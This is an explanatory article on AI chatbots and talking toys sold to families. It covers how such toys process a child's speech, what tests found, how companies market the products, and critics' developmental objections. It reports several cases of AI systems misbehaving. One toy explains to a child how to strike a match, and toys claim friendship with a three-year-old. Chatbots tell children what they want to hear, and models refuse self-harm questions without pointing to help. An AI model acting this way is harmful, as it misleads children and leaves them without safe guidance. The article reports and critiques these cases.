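# AI chatbots marketed to parents and children: design, safety and the objections to them

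## What is sold to families and how it works

AI products for families are apps, chatbots and toys that use software to answer parents or children in ordinary language. Nearly all run on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from a vast body of text and uses them to generate a likely reply, piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT made such programs familiar to the public in 2022, and toy makers and app developers soon adopted the technology. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports an estimated 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025. A letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), cites more than 2,000 Amazon results for "AI toys", priced from under $10 to $999. Both figures are imprecise because neither separates toys that hold a conversation from toys with simpler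 AI.

### Four kinds of product

It helps to sort the products by who uses them, because that decides who sees the software's answer first.

A parent who asks ChatGPT to plan a week of packed lunches or suggest how to explain thunder is using a general-purpose chatbot. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, defines a general-purpose chatbot as an AI system that mainly supports a broad range of tasks. According to Axios' *Chatbots' new job*, many parents already rely on chatbots to make parenting easier, and partly to keep up with their children's questions.

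A parent-operated product, such as Meta's StoryKit, does one job for a child under an adult's control. The user creates or photographs a character, picks a setting such as an enchanted forest, and selects a lesson such as kindness or courage (Hall, *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates 'personalized children's stories'*). The app then produces an illustrated book with narration and music, an audiobook, a text for the parent to read aloud, or a printable file. In July 2026 Meta was offering it in Mexico but not in the United States, and Jha (2026) calls it a limited pilot for adults who want a bedtime story without writing one.

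Meta AI on Teen Accounts is a general-purpose chatbot with a teen mode, a set of instructions, filters and settings that apply only to minors' accounts. Teenagers use the chatbot themselves, and parents have tools to supervise that use. Particle.news' *Meta Launches Insights So Parents Can See Teens' Meta AI Topics* describes a weekly list of the subjects a teenager has raised, such as fitness or mental health, and a control that lets parents block one-on-one chats with AI characters.

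Other products are child-facing, meaning the child talks to them directly. Curio, a Silicon Valley company, sells plush toys with names like Gabbo and Grem that contain a microphone and speaker but no screen. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with an animated face. Amazon sells children's versions of its Alexa smart speakers.

An adult can read what a planning chatbot or story generator produces before a child sees it, although the two may hear an audiobook for the first time together. A talking toy replies directly to the child, so any checking has to happen inside the product unless a parent is in the room.

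### One question, from the microphone to the archive

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked three talking toys the kind of question a five-year-old might ask, such as where the matches are. Their results, published in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, show how much happens between the question and the toy's answer.

AI toys differ in how they start and stop recording. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear, records only while someone holds down a button in its paw, which Murray and colleagues consider the safest arrangement. Miko 3 starts recording when it hears the wake phrase "Hey Miko" and continues for ten seconds after the speaker stops. Curio's rocket, Grok, recorded everything near it whenever it was on, and interrupted the researchers' conversation more than once. Curio now says that a child or parent shakes the toy or presses its power button to start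 recording, and that the microphone then stays on until someone says "shut off" or holds the button down, or the toy goes unused for ten minutes.

The sound then travels over wifi to a server, where speech-recognition software turns it into text. Small children's speech is hard to transcribe. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software swaps, drops or invents as a percentage of the words spoken. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) gives rates of 67 to 85 percent for kindergartners on three older open models, against 19 to 22 percent for fifth-graders. Newer work reports lower rates. *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* (2025) lowered the rate for ages 4 to 6 from 27 to 14 percent on one set of recordings, and *KIRA* (2026) cut a strong model's rate from 13.9 to 8.8 percent by training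 it further on children's speech. A review, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), cites a preschool study in which the software did about as well on children as on adults, at 15 percent. The review also warns that Whisper, a widely used recogniser, can produce words for audio in which nobody spoke.

An error in speech recognition affects every later step. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a play session in which a three-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad", and Gabbo misheard and answered that it was a happy little bot. The Miko 3 robot's software sometimes mistook the robot's own name for "CS GO", the short title of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and the robot began to chat about the game even though the user's age was set to 5. Safeguards include training the software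 on young voices and having the toy ask the child to repeat a doubtful sentence instead of guessing.

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show that the voice was a child's. Some newer models take in sound directly and could in principle detect this, but they tend to neglect cues in the voice, according to *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026). In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) asked three such models to judge the age of speakers under 13. Depending on the model, between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the answers gave the child an age above 13. Each model that gave an answer also mistook some children aged 5 to 11 for adults. The company therefore does better to tell the model the child's age.

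The company's software sends the language model hidden instructions, which developers call a system prompt, along with the child's words. These instructions may set out the toy's name and character, the child's age, and the subjects to avoid. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) let 76 children aged 7 to 9 write part of the prompt by answering questions such as what their toy's job was. The researchers' software then used the answers to guide each of the toy's replies. Curio lets parents add a line too, such as a request for more talk about dinosaurs.

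Telling a model that its user is a child can make its answers much more suitable. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave thirteen models 500 questions that a child might ask and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5 for safety and fit. With no sign that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the hidden instructions stated that the user was a child aged 7–11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The questions were typed and the study concerned children older than five, so the scores are better evidence that such instructions improve answers than of how suitable a chatbot's spoken answers to a kindergartner would be.

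Hidden instructions are only text, and the model may not follow them. *AI Teddy Bears*, a forum post about a $70 talking bear, reports that rewriting the bear's instructions in its app had no effect. When a five-year-old in the Cambridge study told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", which sounds very much like the wording of a rule it had been given.

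Next the language model produces the answer. It breaks the text into small pieces, passes them through many layers of calculation and builds a reply from likely continuations. Most systems add some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Xiao and colleagues note that the software in Hello Barbie, Mattel's 2015 talking doll, instead chose from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines. Staff could have read every line before the doll went on sale, which is impossible with a language model's replies.

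The toys responded differently to questions about matches. Miko 3, set to age 5, suggested looking in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Curio's Grok declined to answer most questions about dangerous objects. Kumma, running on a model from the French company Mistral, explained step by step how to strike a match, while adding that matches were for grown-ups. Developers can train models to avoid such replies, but OpenAI has acknowledged that this training may become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A toy maker can respond by keeping conversations short. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion, but Murray and colleagues judged that this left fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up.

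An output filter is a separate check on the reply before the child hears it. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second AI model that rates the text, and it can block the reply or replace it with a stock line. Miko 3 often answered awkward questions by suggesting that a grown-up could explain better, though an outsider cannot tell whether a filter or the hidden instructions produced that line. Filters miss some unsuitable replies. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, judged 27 percent of the outputs collected from three AI toys unsuitable for children, although all three toys had guardrails. A word list is especially likely to miss a friendly explanation of how to strike a match, because no single word in the explanation is alarming. Blocking too much is also a problem. Arif and colleagues found that 84 percent of answers in the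 self-harm category were refusals without adequate guidance, and a child who asks about self-harm needs to hear which adult to go to.

Speech software then turns the approved text into a synthetic voice. A HackerNoon guide to building such a toy has the language model stream its reply and a second service convert the sentences to speech. That keeps the pauses short, but if the toy starts speaking before the reply is complete, a filter has to approve the beginning without checking the rest. The voice sounds equally confident whether an answer is right or wrong. A company can choose a voice that no child would mistake for someone they know, but the app for the $70 bear offers to clone the user's voice.

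Companies may keep data from children's use of these toys. Curio states that it deletes the audio once it has a transcript and keeps the transcript for 90 days, during which parents can read or delete it. Miko's privacy policy allows the company to store biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. Murray and colleagues could not find a policy for Kumma's data. Stored data can leak, and it can also be misleading. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. The safeguards are short storage, deletion on request and, in principle, an alert to parents when a conversation turns worrying, though none of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested could send one.

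### Rented models and the age of 13

Few toy makers could build a large language model. Training one takes enormous amounts of computing power and, as JCOTS describes, text that companies gather from as much of the internet as they can. Renting one is easier because a developer can open an account with an AI company, send text to the model over the internet and pay for use. The available models come from the market for chatbots for adults, and according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), toys that rely on similar models have the same known faults, including inaccuracy and unsuitable content.

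In 2026, PIRG tested what AI companies ask of developers who want to use their models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked the testers for little more than an email address and a credit card number, while Anthropic also asked whether the product was for minors. The testers built a simulated talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

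It is harder to find out which model a given toy uses. Curio describes its model as built specifically for its toys, but Murray and colleagues found that its privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive children's data. Both may be true if Curio adds its own instructions and filters to a rented model. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claim to use them.

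The AI companies set stricter terms for their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI require users to be at least 13, and Anthropic requires 18. The usual minimum of 13 comes from American privacy law rather than research on child development. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to obtain a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13, and a company that admits only older users avoids most of that work. OpenAI also cautions that ChatGPT may produce output unsuitable for some ages. But these age limits apply to people who use the companies' own chatbots, and a toy maker that pays to use the same model can sell a toy built on it for three-year-olds if it obtains the parents' consent.

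Age-appropriate design means building a product around the abilities and needs of children at a given age, with the protective settings on by default. A toy designed this way for four-year-olds might have a push-to-talk button and give very short answers without a parent having to change any settings. Much of the market falls short of this. Curio's Grok is sold for ages 3 to 12, and hardly any answer about death or sex would suit everyone in that range. Common Sense Media found cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8.

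### What each kind of evidence can answer

Company documents show what a firm promises and how it intends a product to work. Parents and critics explain what they think is at stake, including losses that no test would detect. Surveys record what families do, notice and fear. Only experiments with children can show whether a product changes what they learn or do, and most of these are small and brief. Product tests, in which researchers question a toy or open an account in a minor's name, show what a product can say. Legal records show what the law requires and what someone has alleged or proved against a company.

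Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of the outputs from the toys it tested as unsuitable. In its poll of parents whose children use AI toys, only 4 percent reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33 percent were unsure. Neither figure shows how often toys say unsuitable things in ordinary play, because testers look for bad answers and parents hear only part of what a toy says.

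## How companies present the products to parents

Parents often first hear of these products from the companies that sell them, through advertisements, interviews with executives or app-store listings. The companies tend to promise one of a few things: reassurance for parents of a new baby, relief from planning a household, help with learning, less screen time, or safety. This marketing can't show how families use the products or whether the promises hold. The terms of use are often much more cautious than the marketing.

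### Reassurance for new parents

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, became a father in February 2025. That June he said on OpenAI's own podcast that he had used ChatGPT "constantly" in his son's first weeks. *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* (Freedman, 2025) quotes him conceding that people had long looked after babies without ChatGPT, and adding, "I don't know how I would have done that." By June his questions had moved on from the basics to developmental stages.

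Altman told a fuller story on *The Tonight Show* later that year. According to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman talks parenthood on Fallon*, he was worried that his son was not crawling at six months, and ChatGPT told him that everything was fine. He said he could not imagine working out "how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT". The remark annoyed a lot of people online. The Tom's Guide writer, a mother of three who uses ChatGPT heavily, said she would have asked a paediatrician.

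Chatbots appeal to parents because they answer at three in the morning, and a parent can ask the same question ten times without embarrassment. In this case the answer was very likely right, since many healthy babies are not crawling at six months. But a parent whose baby has a delay could get the same calm answer, and one father's story doesn't show how often that happens. Altman was also talking about his company's main product on both occasions, which is a reason not to treat his experience as typical, though not a reason to doubt that he used it.

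On the podcast he predicted that some people would form "very problematic parasocial relationships" with AI, meaning attachments it cannot return, and that society would have to work out new guardrails. He still expected the benefits to be "tremendous". He said his children would never be smarter than AI and would not mind.

Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her* reports a 2026 conversation between Altman and Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, who both have young sons. When Segall said Altman's technology would reach into every part of her son's life, he answered, "I hope you don't let him use it yet." When she asked when his own son would start, he said "Not for a while" and explained that he wanted the boy to "play in the dirt for now". He had also come to feel strongly about small children using iPads and algorithmic feeds, after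 watching children a little older than his own refuse to give up the iPad.

Altman's two positions are compatible. In 2025 he was an adult using a general-purpose chatbot to ask about a baby, and in 2026 he was answering a question about a child talking to the AI directly. Under OpenAI's minimum age, his son could not use ChatGPT until 2038 anyway. Still, Altman's rule for his own household is much stricter than the practice of toy makers that pay to use models like OpenAI's.

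Smaller developers appeal more directly to parents' wish for reassurance. The App Store listing for Coo Foundation's *Waddle*, a "parenting copilot", suggests questions for a tired parent to type in, such as how to stop a four-year-old from hitting or how to get through bedtime in three steps with "a calm script". The developer promises "No fluff, no fear" and describes the app as built from "thousands of peer-reviewed studies", clinical guidelines and proven parenting frameworks. A language model can draw on excellent studies and still summarise them poorly, so only a trial with parents could show that the advice helps. The listing shows an average score of 5.0 out of 5 from two ratings.

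### Relief from household planning

AI family organisers are for parents who have too much to manage. Van Leuven (2026), in *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT is a daily*, describes both apps and smart calendars. Apps such as Ollie, Cozi and Ava can pull information from a family's emails and calendars and send text messages about the day's activities. They also keep track of birthdays, maintain shared lists and flag deadlines for bills and registrations. Skylight and Cozyla sell smart calendars, which display the family's schedule where everyone can see it and can double as photo albums or charts of the rewards children have earned. In July 2026, Altman suggested having ChatGPT turn the family calendar into a daily podcast for the drive to school.

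A parent who connects an inbox to an organiser hands over information about their child as well as themselves. The software has to read an email to find the registration deadline in it, and messages from schools and clubs are full of children's names, whereabouts and timetables. The parent therefore has to trust the company's privacy terms on the child's behalf. Organisers look like the least risky product in this market because a child may never use one directly.

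Investors in these products cite large market figures. Allison Stern, founder of a venture capital firm that focuses on mothers as consumers, argues that mothers "need outcomes, not interfaces" and that a company which solves their problems gains a market of 85 million American women. She writes that mothers control about $2.4 trillion of consumer spending a year. Van Leuven also cites a market analysis that values AI in childcare and parenting at almost $42 billion by 2035. These figures are best read as sales material. The $2.4 trillion covers everything mothers buy, including groceries, and the 85 million appears to count every mother in the country, including many whose children are adults. The forecast depends on what the analysts counted as childcare AI and on nine years of projected growth.

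OpenAI's *Product Manager, Families* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 5 May, offered $293,000 to $325,000 plus equity for someone to lead the company's family products. The manager would shape how "families, caregivers, and older adults" benefit from AI, and would ideally have built products for parents before. OpenAI introduced the job with a description of its Youth Well-Being team, which builds parental controls, age prediction (software that estimates a user's age) and access to crisis support. It used the same description to advertise a related role for products aimed at teenagers. OpenAI therefore seems to have placed the work of attracting families close to that of protecting their children. It is unclear from the advertisements whether this will make the products safer from the start or put the protective team under pressure to help with growth.

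By mid-July OpenAI had announced nothing specifically for families, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Become Your Family's AI Assistant* (2026). Сизов's *ChatGPT проникає глибше в домогосподарства* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the news site TechCrunch, gives the fullest account of what might follow. Ben Bajarin, a technology consultant, expected AI companies to introduce family plans, profiles for children and teenagers, tutoring, and a memory shared by the whole household. Stephen Balkam, who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, thought OpenAI's hire was needed to fix a product that the company had released without children in mind. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the job.

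The same report published estimates from Sensor Tower, which analyses app use. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is hiring a product manager focused on families and older adults* (2026) gives the main estimate, that nearly one in four US parents with smartphones used ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 percent a year earlier. Google's Gemini reached 32 percent of these parents, Anthropic's Claude 4 percent and Microsoft's Copilot 2 percent. People aged 35 and over made up 31 percent of ChatGPT's users worldwide, up from 26 percent a year earlier.

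Parents' estimated use of ChatGPT rose by about half in one year, which helps explain why OpenAI would want a manager for families. The rise is weaker evidence that parents are raising children with ChatGPT, because the estimate covers any use by a parent. A mother who had the chatbot tidy up a work email counts the same as one who asked it about her child's fever.

### Learning, stories and bedtime

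Google and Amazon go further than OpenAI by offering conversational AI directly to young children. In April 2025 Google emailed parents who manage a child's account through Family Link, its parental-control app, to tell them that children under 13 would soon be able to use Gemini. Engadget's *Kids under 13 will soon get supervised access to Google Gemini* quotes the email as saying that they could "ask questions, get homework help and make up stories". Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link* reports that Google also promised not to train its models on the children's data.

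Google tells parents on its current help page that a child can ask Gemini why the sky is blue, get help with a silly song, or get clues for solving a hard maths problem on their own. Gemini works only after a parent turns it on. The parent gets an email when the child first opens it and can turn it off again. Additional filters for minors are meant to keep Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions.

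Elsewhere on the page, Google warns that the filters are "not perfect", that Gemini can present false information as fact, and that its replies may seem overly encouraging. Google asks parents to explore the tool with their child, supervise its use, and explain that Gemini is not a friend or something to tell secrets or personal problems to. The company had already asked parents in its 2025 email to remind the child that Gemini "can't think for itself or feel emotions", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025).

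This advice is sound, but it leaves parents with a lot of work. A father who hoped Gemini would handle homework questions while he cooked should instead sit with his seven-year-old while the child uses it. He also has to teach the child to keep an emotional distance from a chatbot that is always pleasant and patient. Google bans outside developers' products for minors, which suggests that it accepts children using Gemini only under its own controls.

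Amazon puts more emphasis on the child's independence. According to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, Amazon's Echo Kids speakers come with profiles for children aged 2 to 12, and a parent must log in to change the controls. A child who says "I want a story" can choose between an audiobook and a new story. For a new story, the child suggests ideas for the plot, characters and themes, and Alexa makes up and narrates the rest, according to Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*. In the adventure version, the child keeps deciding what happens next.

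On 9 June, Amazon (2026) launched Sleep Studio, which it calls "a complete bedtime system for families". It plays stories, meditations and calming sounds from the wellness companies Calm and Headspace and the children's audio brand Moshi. Parents set the schedule and playlist in an app, and a 30-minute wind-down then starts automatically each evening. Children can also start it by voice, which Amazon presents as a way for them to take ownership of their routine. Because the feature uses a catalogue of existing material, an adult can listen to a story before a child does, which is an advantage over stories that Alexa makes up on the spot.

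Amazon promises that Sleep Studio will lessen "bedtime friction" and help reduce night wakings. As evidence, it cites a National Sleep Foundation figure that nearly half of American children regularly sleep less than they should. The figure suggests that many children need more sleep, but not that Sleep Studio helps them get it. Supporting that promise would require comparing children's sleep with and without the feature, and Amazon's announcement mentions no such comparison. The announcement also quotes the medical director of Headspace, a child psychiatrist, as saying that Sleep Studio gives parents "one less thing to worry about". Headspace supplies some of the feature's recordings.

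Sleep Studio also suits parents who want less screen time, although Amazon doesn't advertise it that way. It runs on the Echo Dot Kids, a speaker with no display, so a child can hear a bedtime story without a tablet in the room. Curio's plush toys have no screen either. But more elaborate products have less of this appeal. Stories with Alexa shows matching pictures on any compatible Echo with a display, and the adventures require a display.

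### A pet that only adults may keep

In October 2026 Meta released Waddle World, an app that looks like a children's game, in the Philippines. The user hatches a virtual pet, feeds it and plays with it in a pixelated world, much as children did with the Tamagotchi, a pocket toy of the 1990s. The user can also tell the pet about their day, by voice or in writing, and the pet turns the account into an illustrated diary entry. Meta calls the app a "daily journal disguised as a pet" (quoted in Moon, 2026, *Meta's Waddle World is a Tamagotchi-like AI pet app*).

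Journalists disagreed about whom Meta's virtual pet app was for. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, took it for a children's product. Сизов (2026), in *Meta створила додаток для домашніх тварин на основі штучного інтелекту*, notes that Meta's store listing marks it as suitable for people over 18, and Loupia (2026), in *Meta lance un drôle de Tamagotchi dopé à l'IA qui vous écoute*, describes it as free for adults. The listing should settle whom Meta admits. But a ten-year-old who sees a pixelated pet could easily make Hutchinson's mistake, and an age label does not by itself stop anyone from installing an app.

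Meta also says that Waddle World is not a chatbot or an assistant, and that it has "no streaks to protect, no scores to chase". Leaving out streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) is a welcome design choice, since many apps use them to make people feel they must come back. The claim that it is not a chatbot is harder to accept, because software that listens to an account of someone's day, remembers it and composes a reply does most of what a chatbot does, even if it looks like a pet. The app can also send a weekly email based on what it has learned about the user, which is a mild reminder. According to Hutchinson, it collects location, contact information and a user ID, which he finds hard to reconcile with its cute packaging.

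Meta's stated age limit for the app may well be a response to lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Character.AI ran a service of chatbot characters. Reporters have suggested this link, though Meta has not given the lawsuits as a reason.

### Promises and terms side by side

Companies now use safety as a selling point. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, dated 18 August 2026, OpenAI offers parents a version of the chatbot "built for learning, backed by protections". The table compares that promise with others and lists the conditions of use and the support each company gives for its claims.

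| Product | What the company promises | Who may use it | What the company offers as evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Answers and reassurance about a baby | People aged 13 and over | Altman's experience as a father | Tom's Guide |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Help with learning and critical thinking, with stronger protections | Users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18 | Its earlier work on parental controls and age prediction | OpenAI |
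| Gemini for under-13s | Answers, stories and clues for schoolwork | Children with a supervised account, after a parent turns it on | No study on its page for parents | Google |
| Stories with Alexa | New stories from the child's own ideas | Children with a profile, or on a device in Kids Mode, with a Kids+ subscription | No study on its help page | Amazon |
| Sleep Studio | Easier bedtimes and fewer wakings | Families with a Kids+ profile on an Echo | A figure on how many children sleep too little | Amazon |
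| Waddle World | A restful pet and diary, with no pressure to return | Adults, in the Philippines only | The absence of streaks and scores | Сизов |
| Waddle (parenting copilot) | Routines and scripts for everyday problems | Parents, to whom the listing is addressed | "Thousands of peer-reviewed studies" | Coo Foundation |

Google probably has the widest gap between its promises and its terms. Its examples show a curious child using Gemini alone, but it asks for an adult to supervise, check the facts and explain what the software is. Google does not offer Gemini for supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and gives no reason on its help page.

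With Amazon, the difference is mostly cost. Sleep Studio comes at "no additional cost" with an Echo Kids device, but it requires a Kids+ subscription, and the device includes six or twelve months of one. After that, a family whose child has grown used to the nightly wind-down has to pay to keep it. Stories with Alexa also requires the subscription, along with access to Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, and either Kids Mode or a profile that recognises the child's voice.

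Coo Foundation tells parents that their family details "stay private". Its App Store privacy label lists data "not linked to you", Apple's term for information that an app may collect without tying it to the user's identity. Both statements can be true, but a parent who reads only the first might conclude that the app collects no data.

OpenAI can keep its promise only if it can tell which users are teenagers. The company moves people into ChatGPT for Teens when they give their age as 13 to 17, or when its software estimates that they are under 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 would therefore get the ordinary ChatGPT, without the protections OpenAI advertised to parents, if the software also estimated that they were an adult.

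## Why parents and critics object, and the replies

On Friday 31 July 2026, Altman posted on X about a "cool use case" he had heard the night before for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. Parents would connect their family calendars to ChatGPT and explain their children's interests. Every morning it would produce a podcast for the drive to school, with items on one child's soccer game, a sibling's birthday and some news. The best-known reply came from Alex Hirsch, who created the Disney cartoon *Gravity Falls*. He wrote, "What if you just talked to your children?" NextDraft's *Altman’d States* reprints both posts.

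By 2 August, Hirsch's reply had about ten times as many likes as Altman's post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼提出用AI打造亲子晨间播客，遭网友批评* (2026). The gap had grown by 8 August, when QbitAI's *奥特曼的ChatGPT育儿大法，捅了马蜂窝* (2026) counted about 202,000 likes for Hirsch and 11,000 for Altman. Surveys are a much better guide to how many parents agree with Hirsch, because X users are not a representative sample of parents and may like a reply only because they enjoy seeing an executive lose an argument.

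QbitAI read the critics as objecting to software that would choose what parents and children talk about on the way to school, not to software that organises a family's week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar point the next day. He posted that OpenAI's staff disliked getting requests for help from ChatGPT, although they would gladly do the same job for a colleague. He concluded that people want AI to save them time or improve their time together, not to come between them. He was writing about offices, so the post is hard to read as a rebuke to Altman.

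In *Should AI Be Making a Podcast for Your Kid's Commute?*, Tsiao (2026) doubts that the podcast would save anyone time. Tsiao, who writes for Plugged In, a media guide from the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, points out that parents must already know their children's interests and schedules to type them in. This slightly overstates the work, since a connected calendar updates itself. But the drive takes just as long with or without a podcast. The parent saves only the effort of thinking of something to say, and Tsiao finds it upsetting that anyone would treat this as a chore.

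A lot therefore depends on what the podcast would replace. It would replace conversation in a family that chats all the way to school, but only the radio in a family where the children usually listen to it and look out of the window. In the second family, an item about Saturday's match might even start a conversation. The same question applies to every product in this market.

### Less talk between parent and child

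Hirsch's joke is based on a theory of child development. Young children learn language, and much of what they know about other people, through contingent talk, in which an adult responds promptly to what the child has just said or done. Parents and small children have limited waking hours together. If a product fills some of those hours, the child gets less of this talk and learns less from it.

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, gives deaf children cochlear implants. NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) describes how some of her patients learned to speak with relative ease after the operation, while others had a much harder time although they could now hear. Suskind concluded from this that, besides hearing, children need a great deal of back-and-forth with their caregivers in the first years of life. In her book *Human Raised*, she worries that people will use AI companions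 as a substitute for it.

She draws on the psychologist Patricia Kuhl, who proposed that social interaction opens a "social gate" in a young child's brain and so makes learning possible. In a 2003 experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, American nine-month-olds spent twelve sessions with a Mandarin speaker and could afterwards tell apart Mandarin sounds that English does not distinguish. Babies who got the same material on video, or as sound alone, did not learn to do this. In a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, toddlers learned new verbs from an adult on a live video call, but not from a recording of the adult talking to another child. Whether the adult responds to the child seems to matter more than whether they are in the same room.

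This theory implies different verdicts on different AI products. Altman's podcast belongs with television because it cannot respond to a child, but a talking toy can. Suskind accepts that AI may open the social gate as no earlier technology could, which is why she considers it both promising as a teacher and dangerous as a companion. So critics of talking toys can't assume that children learn nothing from them, and have to show that the toy takes the place of a person. Experiments on AI reading partners bear directly on the question of learning.

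A chatbot can replace other things a child would do, including talking to a parent, and how much it replaces can change within an afternoon. The Guardian's *‘My son genuinely believed it was real’* (2025) describes Josh, a father in Ohio whose four-year-old had been talking to him about Thomas the Tank Engine for 45 minutes. Josh had chores to do, so he handed over his phone with ChatGPT in voice mode. For the first few minutes it replaced very little, since Josh had already listened for longer than many parents would. When he came back two hours later, the boy was still talking, and the transcript ran to more than 10,000 words. Josh wrote that he would never be able to compete. By then ChatGPT had replaced whatever else the boy might have done in those two hours, including going back to his father.

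For other families, the alternative to a chatbot is silence. A mother may speak Tigrinya at home and read English slowly, while the school's emails and her son's library books are in English. If a chatbot translates the emails and reads him a book, it does something she could not have done that evening. Talk that responds to what a child says or does helps the child in any language, so she would lose something only if she came to think that the chatbot's English was worth more to her son than her own stories in Tigrinya. A tool that gave her a story to read aloud in Tigrinya might well lead to more talk at home.

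A device in the room doesn't always reduce conversation. In a study published in 2019, Erin Beneteau and colleagues placed Alexa speakers in ten families' homes for four weeks and examined what happened when Alexa misunderstood someone. Family members helped each other by suggesting simpler words or a different emphasis, and parents used the failures to teach children how to speak to the device. Parents may not have wanted conversations about Alexa, but they and their children were still talking to each other.

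Tsiao also fears that, in the longer term, children who grow used to chatbots may find it harder to develop social skills. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but for now it is only a prediction, because conversational toys built on language models are too new for anyone to have followed children from their first such toy through primary school.

### Affection that nobody feels

Attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the 1950s, holds that babies bond with the few people who reliably respond to them. A child with a secure bond explores more boldly because she has someone to come back to, and she carries expectations from that bond into later relationships. Rachel Franz and Susan Linn of Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, apply the theory to talking toys in *AI Under 6*. They argue that such a toy invites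 the same bond by responding warmly, although nobody behind the response cares about the child. A three-year-old can't be expected to see this, so she gives affection and trust to a machine at the age when she most needs to learn how people treat one another.

Some toy companies give critics evidence for this argument. When Franz posed as a three-year-old and asked Curio's Gabbo whether it was her friend, it answered, "Absolutely! We're the best of friends." Miko's tagline promises "Genuine friendship". In The New York Times' *They're stuffed animals, they're also AI chatbots*, the journalist Amanda Hess recalls telling Gabbo's companion Grem that she, like the toy, had dots on her skin. Grem declared them "dot buddies". Hess decided not to introduce the toy to her own children because it was so quick to claim a bond over a shared feature.

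The risk is more serious for older children who confide in chatbots. In Axios' *AI companions*, Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, objects to chatbots telling a child that they understand her better than her brother does. In the worst case, Kim says, a child with suicidal thoughts would turn to such a chatbot instead of a person who could help.

Defenders can answer that children have always loved things that cannot love them back, and are less confused about it than adults fear. The evidence on confusion is mixed. Ying Xu, a professor of education at Harvard, studied children aged three to six with a Google Home Mini speaker and found that most thought it was not alive, but majorities also believed it could think and feel. Xu, quoted in the Guardian, says she would worry more about a child who believes that the AI chooses to talk to them. She explains that children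 begin to separate living things from objects in infancy, but usually don't understand the difference well until the age of nine or ten.

Parents sometimes cause the confusion themselves. Saral Kaushik, a software engineer in Yorkshire, had ChatGPT play an astronaut on the International Space Station for his four-year-old, and presented a packet of freeze-dried ice cream as a gift from the astronaut. The boy was thrilled, but Kaushik grew uneasy at how completely his son believed it and told him he had been talking to a computer. This seems mostly harmless, since parents have always staged such things at Christmas and Kaushik was there to end the game.

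Something similar applies to comforting untruths. In Axios' *How ChatGPT is joining family conversations* (2025), a father named Trebas says ChatGPT tends to give his children the answers they want to hear, and admits that he does the same. When they ask whether they are safe, he tells them they are, though he thinks nobody is. Unlike ChatGPT, he can also lock the door, and he will still be there in the morning if they are frightened again.

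Nomisha Kurian, then an education researcher at the University of Cambridge, called this problem the "empathy gap" in a 2024 paper. She says a chatbot can produce sympathetic language without understanding what a child feels or needs, yet a child is more likely than an adult to treat it as a confidant. The more convincing its sympathy, the more a child may reveal to it, and the more important it becomes that the chatbot responds well, which it is badly placed to do.

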